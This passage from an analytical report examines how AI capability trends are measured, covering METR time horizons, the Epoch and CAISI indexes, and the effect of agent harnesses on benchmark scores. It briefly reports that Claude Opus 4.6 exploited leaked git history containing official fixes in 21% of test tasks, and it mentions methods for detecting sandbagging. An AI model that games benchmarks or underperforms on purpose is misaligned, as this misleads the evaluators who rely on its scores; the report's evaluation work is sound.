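METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes between versions. The table supports this for most individual horizons, but a trend depends on the gaps between old and new models, and the horizon of the oldest model in the comparison fell the most when the software changed. On the old tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 31 times that of GPT-4o under Vivaria (5.0 doublings) and 45 times under Inspect (5.5 doublings). The doubling time implied by this pair is therefore about 10% shorter on the new software, even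 with the tasks unchanged. Two models with wide error ranges cannot establish the size of this effect, but they make it unsafe to assume that switching software leaves the growth rate unchanged.

Moving o3 from Vivaria to Inspect lowered its time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Random variation between runs may explain much of this difference. But an evaluator who measured the software's effect only on the old tasks and used it to correct results on the new ones would have adjusted o3's horizon in the wrong direction.

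Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from 122 to 164 minutes, although its success rates did not differ significantly. Small changes in score can shift a horizon a lot when few tasks have lengths near it.

### A link that rests on seven models

If the two versions differ, an analyst might try to convert one scale into the other, as NAEP's analysts do. Costa fitted such a conversion to seven models with horizons under both versions:

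log₂(new horizon) = constant + slope × log₂(old horizon)

A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. Costa's estimate was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The change of version would then shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which is most of the drop to the 131 days that METR reported.

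The interval is too wide for that conversion to be very useful. At the lower end, the new version shortens the doubling time from 165 days to 162, so nearly all of the apparent speed-up would have come from something else, such as the different selection of models in the two trends. At the upper end, it shortens the doubling time to 119 days, which would more than account for the speed-up.

Linking two test versions requires test-takers at many levels, but METR's January 2026 comparison has a large gap. Two of its seven models have old horizons below 10 minutes, and the other five have old horizons between 56 and 289 minutes. The two with the shortest horizons are both versions of GPT-4, so any peculiarity of that model, such as trouble with a particular way of calling tools, affects both. Costa recalculated the slope seven times, leaving out a different model each time. It ranged from 1.126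 to 1.275, so no single model produced the result.

The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, although their confidence intervals span a factor of three or more. Costa presents the fit as a diagnostic rather than a finished conversion.

Even if the true slope were 1.206, a study of this size would detect the difference from 1 only about 63% of the time. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take 31 models, more than twice as many as METR re-ran. Using models with a wider spread of scores would also make the slope estimate more precise. Costa recommends choosing the shared models in advance, from different developers and across the whole range of earlier scores.

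### Which results depend on the analysis

In March 2026 METR revised the horizons again, this time without changing the tasks, software or runs. It corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty in the statistical fit that keeps the curve's coefficients small. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

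Such choices affect strong models more because the suite contains few tasks that they fail. Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. Its 50% horizon then depends on how steeply the analyst assumes success declines with task length. With a slope of β = 0.6 the horizon is 9.9 hours, and correcting the slope to a slightly steeper 0.7 lowers it by 20%, to 7.9 hours. A weaker model has plenty of tasks on either side of its horizon, so the data determine where its success rate crosses 50% and the slope hardly matters.

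A 20% cut in a time horizon is about a third of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it delays the crossing of any threshold by six weeks. It affects the trend less. The January figures show 6.5 doublings between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so even if the full cut applied only to the newer model, the doubling time between them would lengthen by only about 5%.

ErnestScribbler found a similar contrast. Varying the human times changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but taking people's failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who succeed at a hard task tend to be the quick ones, so the task looks shorter than it is. At the same 131 days per doubling, the higher horizons would mean that models reach a threshold roughly seven to ten weeks earlier. Allowing for uncertainty in the human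 times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

The doubling time holds up because an error that is the same for every model cancels out. However, the version 1.1 tasks introduced an error that does not cancel, because it differs between short and long tasks or between old and new models.

Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The reanalysis replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems. To test it, Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. It is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it is nearly flat, meaning that tasks in that range are about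 equally hard for AI.

The old GPT-4 models' drop from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes lies entirely inside the flat stretch, where it corresponds to only a small difference in difficulty. Some of Fithian's estimates for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals, but the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. A trend since 2023 begins in the flat stretch, so some of its early doublings took less improvement than later ones.

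Fithian does not dispute the exponential growth. Fitting the curves does not involve model release dates, so the analysis could not have produced the trend by assuming it. Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore be more reliable as a measure of relative ability than of human time. They could still show whether progress is speeding up, but a safety policy that sets its threshold in hours also needs the conversion into human time to be right.

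The time horizon also depends on the level of reliability chosen. Someone worried about a single successful attack needs a horizon at low reliability, while someone deciding whether to trust an agent unsupervised needs one at high reliability, which is far less certain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises a reanalysis by Moss that allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. This changed the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, by about a factor of ten. Much of the difference comes from how the horizon is defined, because 80% success on a typical two-hour task is easier to reach than 80% success across all two-hour tasks, some of which are unusually hard.

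One measure of reliability changed little between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao also describes, estimated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. On average, the ordinary horizon was 2.33 times as long as this one in version 1.0 and 2.39 times as long in version 1.1. Both horizons come from the same tasks, so errors in the human times largely cancel in the ratio.

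### Running out of long tasks

All of these analyses are limited to the range of the existing tasks, and models soon reached the top of that range. The longest tasks took people up to about 30 hours. Cotra recounts that in METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. In May METR added its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

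In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, hoping that 38 of METR's hardest software tasks would quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model in METR's evaluations had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. It judged the results consistent with an advance roughly on trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR was now using the trend to help interpret a model it could no longer measure fully. That works while progress is steady, but an early warning most needs to catch a sudden acceleration, which could look the same as steady progress when the test cannot establish an upper limit.

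The record also had gaps. In the spring of 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, and it advises readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models. It has limited staff, and each evaluation takes time. If nobody has measured the first model to cross a threshold, the trend still gives an expected date for the crossing but can't confirm that it happened.

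Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, known as TH2. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tasks have estimated human completion times far longer than any in the original set. Human time is therefore still the common scale for old and new tasks. The old tasks are of little use for checking the upper end of that scale, because the strongest models solve nearly all of them, while weaker models fail nearly all of the new ones. Only models of middling strength have informative results on both.

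The doubling time in the update is 3.6 months, which is between version 1.1's figures of 2.9 months for models since 2024 and 4.3 months for models since 2023. The new figure alone is therefore not evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. Determining that would require comparing the trends fitted to the old and new tasks, using the same models over the same period.

Fithian warns that the nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty may not continue for tasks longer than those in the present range. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become unusually steep. If it flattened, time horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in ability.

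Zhao found a related problem in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using a synthetic task whose steps a program could check one by one. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, accuracy on the first steps, which both lengths shared, fell every time. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest single cause. The beginning of a long task is therefore not equivalent to a short task, and an analyst cannot calculate success on a week of work by multiplying success rates from single days. The size of the effect on METR's tasks is unknown.

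The November update also included tasks that a program cannot easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI reported a similar result that week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

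The original suite consists mainly of self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, because a program can score these the same way for every model. METR had already found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A time horizon can therefore grow steadily while the abilities it leaves out improve more slowly, or later catch up quickly. The grades for evaluation design improved over the year, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

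## Indexes that link many benchmarks: Epoch and CAISI

METR's suite no longer had enough long tasks, and most benchmarks become too easy even sooner, often within a year or two. A capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so a trend can continue as individual benchmarks stop being useful. Epoch AI builds its index largely from published results, including scores that other organisations obtained with their own harnesses. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), builds one from its own tests and keeps the harness and token budgets nearly constant.

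### How overlapping models join benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the item response formula from school testing, treating each benchmark as a single question with a difficulty and a slope (the counterpart of a question's discrimination). The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

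A benchmark's slope determines how much a gain in capability raises the score. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The two benchmarks are equally difficult, but a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two on one scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and last year's best model scores 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one. The formula puts this model 1.39 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1.39 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 2.77 units harder. This year's model scores 60% on the new benchmark, which puts it 3.18 units above the old one's difficulty. It does not need to take the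 old benchmark, where it would score about 96%, which would reveal little about its ability.

The result depends on the slopes. If the new benchmark's slope is really 2, the same scores put this year's model only 2.28 units above the old benchmark's difficulty. One shared model is not enough to estimate the slope, so the index needs several shared models with scores well away from 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

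The scale also needs a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that because it fits all the data together, new results can still shift the value of any other model, even one that nobody has retested.

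### The cost of averages and outside scores

Epoch AI uses each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. This lets it include more benchmarks, but it loses the main defence against drift, which is removing individual faulty questions. NAEP's analysts could find three such questions among 195 and remove them from the link. With only an average, an analyst must keep or drop the whole benchmark. The weighting also becomes arbitrary. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the answers would be the same.

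Individual answers can also reveal when a score is misleading. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to such answers from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. They could detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and cases where a provider had changed the model behind its service.

The outside scores have a different problem, because evaluators often used different harnesses for different models on the same benchmark. In the example above, suppose a poor harness had lowered last year's model's score on the new benchmark from 20% to 10%. The new benchmark would appear 0.81 units harder, and every later model tested on it would appear 0.81 units more capable. When benchmarks share many models, errors like this tend to cancel out if they are unrelated, but not if evaluators generally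 gave older models worse harnesses.

Developers may also report their own scores selectively. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) traced the origin of 4,605 scores from Epoch AI's public database. About 23% came from Epoch AI's own tests, 34% from outside leaderboards and 26% from developers, while the rest had no stated source. The developers' share was 40% on the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to connect older and newer models, so selective reporting would do the most damage there.

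Despite these weaknesses, the index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the others, and the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The index is less good at describing models with specialized strengths. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models did the opposite. This matters a lot for early warning because a model could be unusually good at one dangerous task and still have an unremarkable index value.

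### How fast an index could detect a speed-up

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration, such as might occur if AI systems took over AI research. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily and then twice as fast, and benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy scores from these and fitted the index to the scores without access to the true capabilities. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models and declared an acceleration if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend.

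With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

But when the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Suppose a real acceleration occurs in one observation period out of ten and the method always catches it. Then 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

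Even a correct alarm might come late. If a threshold is 12 months away at the old pace, doubling the pace leaves six months, and detecting the change would take two or three of them. If the threshold is only six months away at the old pace, at most one month would remain after detection.

The simulation also assumes a single sharp change, although a real acceleration might be gradual. It treats measurement error as noise, but if most evaluators adopted better harnesses in the same few months, their scores would rise together, and the index would show an acceleration that came partly from the harnesses.

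On real data, the method placed a bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold change that Ho and colleagues were looking for. The method also found the bend only in hindsight, using data up to November 2025. A straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

### Three measures accelerated and WeirdML did not

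*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) compared four measures: the index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics index and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

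For the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysis could not determine the exact growth rate. The three measures are also not fully independent, because the mathematics index and the main index share some benchmarks, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

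On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and there are several possible reasons why it showed no acceleration:

- The setup may hide the gains. A model that has become better at using tools or at correcting its work over dozens of steps cannot show it in five attempts.
- Developers may have trained their models for other conditions. In that case the models really have improved less at this kind of work, and WeirdML measures that correctly.
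- There may be too little early data. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's steady line may reflect both the restrictive setup and training aimed at other tasks, and also points to the short record. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could give old and new models more attempts and tools on the same problems. A wider gap between generations would reveal progress that the original setup had obscured. Running more models from 2023 and early 2024 would lengthen the record. Until someone runs these tests, the steady line is weak evidence that progress was steady. Anyone who relied on WeirdML alone could have expected a threshold much later than the other three measures implied.

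By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index was growing by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, compared with 6 for the best earlier ones. For early December, the trend predicted about 169, with a 90% prediction interval for the next leading model of 165 to 175. That interval is as wide as eight months of progress, which is large compared with the warning a developer would want. Such wide intervals also make a slowdown hard to notice. By mid-August, the trend had risen to 164.5 while the highest value was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, but 162.5 was within the prediction interval for that date.

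### CAISI's fixed harness and budgets

CAISI's index covers fewer models than Epoch's but is more controlled. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, CAISI (2026) used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fitted results on individual tasks instead of benchmark averages, and gave each field equal weight. Its item response formula does not give tasks different slopes, so it assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving any given task.

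For tasks that require an agent, CAISI ran every model through the same simple harness, the ReAct agent supplied with Inspect. It also fixed the budget per task at 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified, and at a million on a cybersecurity benchmark and on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the weights. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. For example, a model that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct tokens, with repeats bringing its total input to 10 million, uses 346,000 weighted tokens.

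CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not train on. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was level with leading US models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench.

The setup is not completely fixed. CAISI used each developer's recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and adapted its harness for ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. On mathematics it used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. Such a difference is large near the top of a scale. If all the problems were equally hard, a model that fell from 97% to 90% would lose 222 points in mathematics, more than the overall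 gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI also tested the US models in the GLM-5.2 report with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability.

That report includes a separate index for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The lag was about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity, the field of most concern. Anyone using the general index to predict when such a model would reach a given level of hacking skill would have predicted a date about two months too late.

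Epoch AI's mixed scores and CAISI's controlled tests lead to similar rankings. Epoch AI also places DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2. The gaps between models agree less well:

| Model | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 149.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 149.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 158.7 |

On CAISI's scale, Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to DeepSeek V4 Pro than to GPT-5.5, while on Epoch AI's scale it is closer to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the disagreement, but any trend drawn from the scores depends on the size of these gaps.

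### Testing the anchors for drift

Zhu's price study shows how much the gaps can matter. To measure how quickly AI became cheaper at constant quality, Zhu built a capability scale from 64 benchmarks, ten of which served as anchors. Each anchor needed at least ten scores for models released before July 2024 and at least ten for later models, and it still had to distinguish the later models from one another.

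Zhu then checked whether each anchor was equally hard for older and newer models of the same estimated capability. If a newer model scores higher, the anchor has probably become easier, perhaps because its answers entered the training data. Of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way, six showed such differences. Having so many suspect anchors makes the test less reliable, because the capability estimates come from the same anchors. Zhu also planned to compare models from before and after each benchmark's publication, but could not do so for seven of the ten because almost every model in the data was newer than the benchmark.

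Removing the six suspect anchors hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it reduced the estimated annual price fall at constant quality. The estimate shrank from 59% to 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, and from 40% to 29% with the method Zhu had chosen in advance. The second difference could be due to chance.

The effect on a capability trend may be smaller. The average capability of the models on sale between January 2025 and July 2026 rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six suspect ones. This does not prove that the growth rate is sound, because a uniform stretch of the scale would not show up in standard deviations. Developers of an index meant to measure growth should therefore recalculate its trend without the suspect anchors, since an unchanged ranking does not show that the growth rate is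 sound.

### Few models and unequal units

Critics of item response models for AI argue that the estimates are unstable when the models are few and closely related. Epoch AI's data also have problems with high scores. New benchmarks have few of them at first, which Ho and colleagues say probably makes those benchmarks look harder than they are. Old benchmarks have too many perfect scores. The formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI now records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) found that the value used for perfect scores affects the results.

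Epoch AI has responded in part by reporting the uncertainty better. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives each model a range of plausible values. Epoch AI also now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. CAISI's simpler formula has fewer numbers to estimate, and its task-level results provide much more data per model. Related models are still not independent under either approach, so a range calculated as if they were will be too narrow.

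A more basic objection is that no capability scale has equal units. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this spacing depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve shape could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. The size of Claude Opus 4.6's advance also depends on the scale used. The model more than doubled its predecessor's time horizon, so in hours it added more than all earlier AI progress combined. On Epoch AI's index it added 5 points, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

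The objection applies to claims of acceleration, because stretching the upper part of a scale makes steady progress look faster. Around 2024, evaluators introduced many harder benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. METR's suite also moves from very short tasks to longer ones with many steps. Such changes could have produced part of the acceleration seen in several measures at once, though they would not have affected WeirdML V2, which is a single benchmark. Nobody has shown that they account for all of the acceleration, but agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it appears.

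Epoch AI acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index. CAISI's points have a definite meaning, because each additional point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But this applies only to benchmark tasks, and only if CAISI's formula holds.

An early warning doesn't need equal units if the threshold is on the same scale as the models, because stretching the scale moves both together and leaves the crossing date unchanged. The units matter when someone extrapolates a trend, and the useful test then is whether earlier trends on that scale predicted later models' scores, as Epoch AI checked in April. CAISI's comparisons with dated models require only that the scale rank models correctly. One such comparison found that GLM-5.2 matches the hacking ability of a model released four months earlier.

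## One model, several harnesses: how far scores move

CAISI uses one simple harness for all its comparisons of agents. Several groups have tested how much the choice of harness matters by giving the same model the same tasks in different harnesses.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of them (±3.6 points) in a standard harness called SWE-Agent, according to the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who want every published score to include a description of its harness, compare this with 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the top six models in the standard harness.

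The higher figure is less well documented. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took it from Morph, which sells AI models and a code-search tool for agents, and a chart by Quesma (2026) marks it as self-reported. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports a lower score from an outside run. The software company Augment ran Opus 4.5 on the same 731 tasks in three harnesses, and the model scored 49.8% in Claude Code. Augment sells Auggie, one of the other two harnesses, so it had an interest in Claude Code's result being low.

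The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that doesn't sell a harness, runs every model in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.5 scores 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% that Anthropic reported.

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
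| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported, listed by Quesma | 55.4% |

Claude Code's lead over the standard harness is either 4 or 10 points, depending on whose run one accepts. In Augment's run, the plain harness Terminus-2 did about as well as the commercial products, so these results don't show that elaborate harnesses beat plain ones. SWE-Agent may suit this model badly. GPT-5.2-Codex's scores vary by a similar amount, from 41.0% in Scale's harness to 46.5% in Augment's run of Codex and 56.4% in the developer's own harness, according to Morph.

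The setup behind Scale's leaderboard is only partly fixed. Its five highest entries come from another harness, mini-swe-agent, and some older entries had a limit of 50 steps instead of 250. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 51.9%, six points more than Opus 4.5, but only Opus 4.6 ran in mini-swe-agent. Since Opus 4.5 reached 51.4% in Terminus-2, much of the six-point gain may come from the change of harness.

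The change may also have let some models cheat. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report that the project copies given to models included each project's later history, which contained the official fix. SWE-Agent hid the history folder from models, but mini-swe-agent did not. In a test of 100 tasks, Opus 4.6 exploited the exposed history in 21%. The maintainers fixed the problem that month, but Scale has not published which version of the harness produced each score.

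### When a harness fails a model

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs the same models in several harnesses, has recorded larger gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite its results on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points.

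CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce published scientific results. HAL first tested Opus 4.5 on it with HAL's own harness, CORE-Agent. About a week later, HAL announced a much higher score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had told the team that a harness using Claude Code did far better, especially after corrections to the grading, and the team confirmed this. HAL's page on *Claude Code* lists Opus 4.5 at 78% on this benchmark, against 42% for Opus 4.1 in the same harness. The benchmark went from unsolved to solved without a new model. If a company had treated solving it as a capability threshold, the first test would have placed Opus 4.5 below the threshold when the model could already cross it.

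Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested harnesses more systematically. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a repository. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and memory handling, and scripts awarded partial credit for each finished part of a task. The scores for four of the models in five of the harnesses were:

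| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Goose | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 61.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 25.9 | 34.3 |

For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst of the seven harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. Yao and colleagues traced part of this gap to mismatched tools. In 261 runs they inspected, Qwen in Goose made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, nearly all of them attempts to read a file with a command that Goose lacks. Other models read files through Goose's command line instead. Qwen's score of 25.9 in Goose is a poor measure of its ability to do the work, since it scored 65.1 in a harness that had the command.

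The size of the effect also depends on what counts as success. GLM-5.3 completed tasks in full 36% of the time in OpenCode and 22% of the time in Codex, although its average scores in the two differed by less than 2 points. Yao and colleagues also chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. This raised the rate of complete success by about 2.6 points over a single shared harness but barely changed the average score. A best-effort setup may therefore matter more when a threshold requires an entire attack or research project to succeed.

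Zhang, Xu and colleagues built three harnesses, from a minimal one to a full one that checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state after a mistake. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, going from the minimal to the full harness raised the scores of three models by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. They concluded that harnesses can matter more than models. But they had chosen models that were close together on a public leaderboard, which keeps the differences between models small. If an old model were compared with a new one, the model could matter more than the harness.

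They also found that changing the harness reversed which of two models scored higher in six of nine comparisons. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle harness, which amounts to one extra success over two runs of 100 tasks.

### How much a rerun changes

A model can give different answers to the same task on different runs, so some of the score gap between two harnesses may be due to chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a small study, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They ran three models on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using each of its four harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in the best harness and 8 in the worst, and GPT-4o solved 10 and 6.

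They then reran Sonnet 4.6 without changes in the harness where it had solved 11 tasks. This time it solved 13, a difference of two tasks, compared with three from changing the harness. None of the differences between the best and worst harness was statistically significant, and the study presents them as rough estimates.

More tasks reduce this noise but do not remove it. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once. If two in 15 of their results would also flip on a rerun, half in each direction, each average over 274 tasks would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would then differ by about 4 points on average by chance. Partial credit probably makes the real noise smaller, but a gap of 5 points among seven harnesses is weak evidence that any of them is better.

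Agreement across models is stronger evidence that the harnesses differ. Six of the ten models in *Harness-Bench* scored lowest with Nanobot, which would be very unlikely if all seven harnesses were equally good. Chance also cannot explain Qwen's 39-point gap between harnesses.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most of its time horizons in two general harnesses, and critics say this understates progress. By 2025, many programmers were using models through Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. If these products make models more capable than METR's harnesses do, METR's horizons are too short, and if the products also improved during the year, its estimate of the growth rate is too low.

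METR tested the complaint in February 2026. One of its two general harnesses, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each step, several others propose actions and still others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated one. METR already had horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

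METR compared each pair of horizons with a bootstrap. It drew random samples from its results, with repeats allowed, recalculated both horizons for each sample and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected from two equally good harnesses. Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

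METR also checked whether the token limit was holding back Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The model had a budget of 8 million tokens in both harnesses, and its results in Claude Code were still improving somewhat near that limit. When METR repeated the Claude Code runs with 32 million tokens, the horizon barely changed. METR did not do this check for GPT-5, which had 16 million tokens.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial harnesses did no better. These harnesses are mostly meant for programmers who check the agent's work and answer its questions, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

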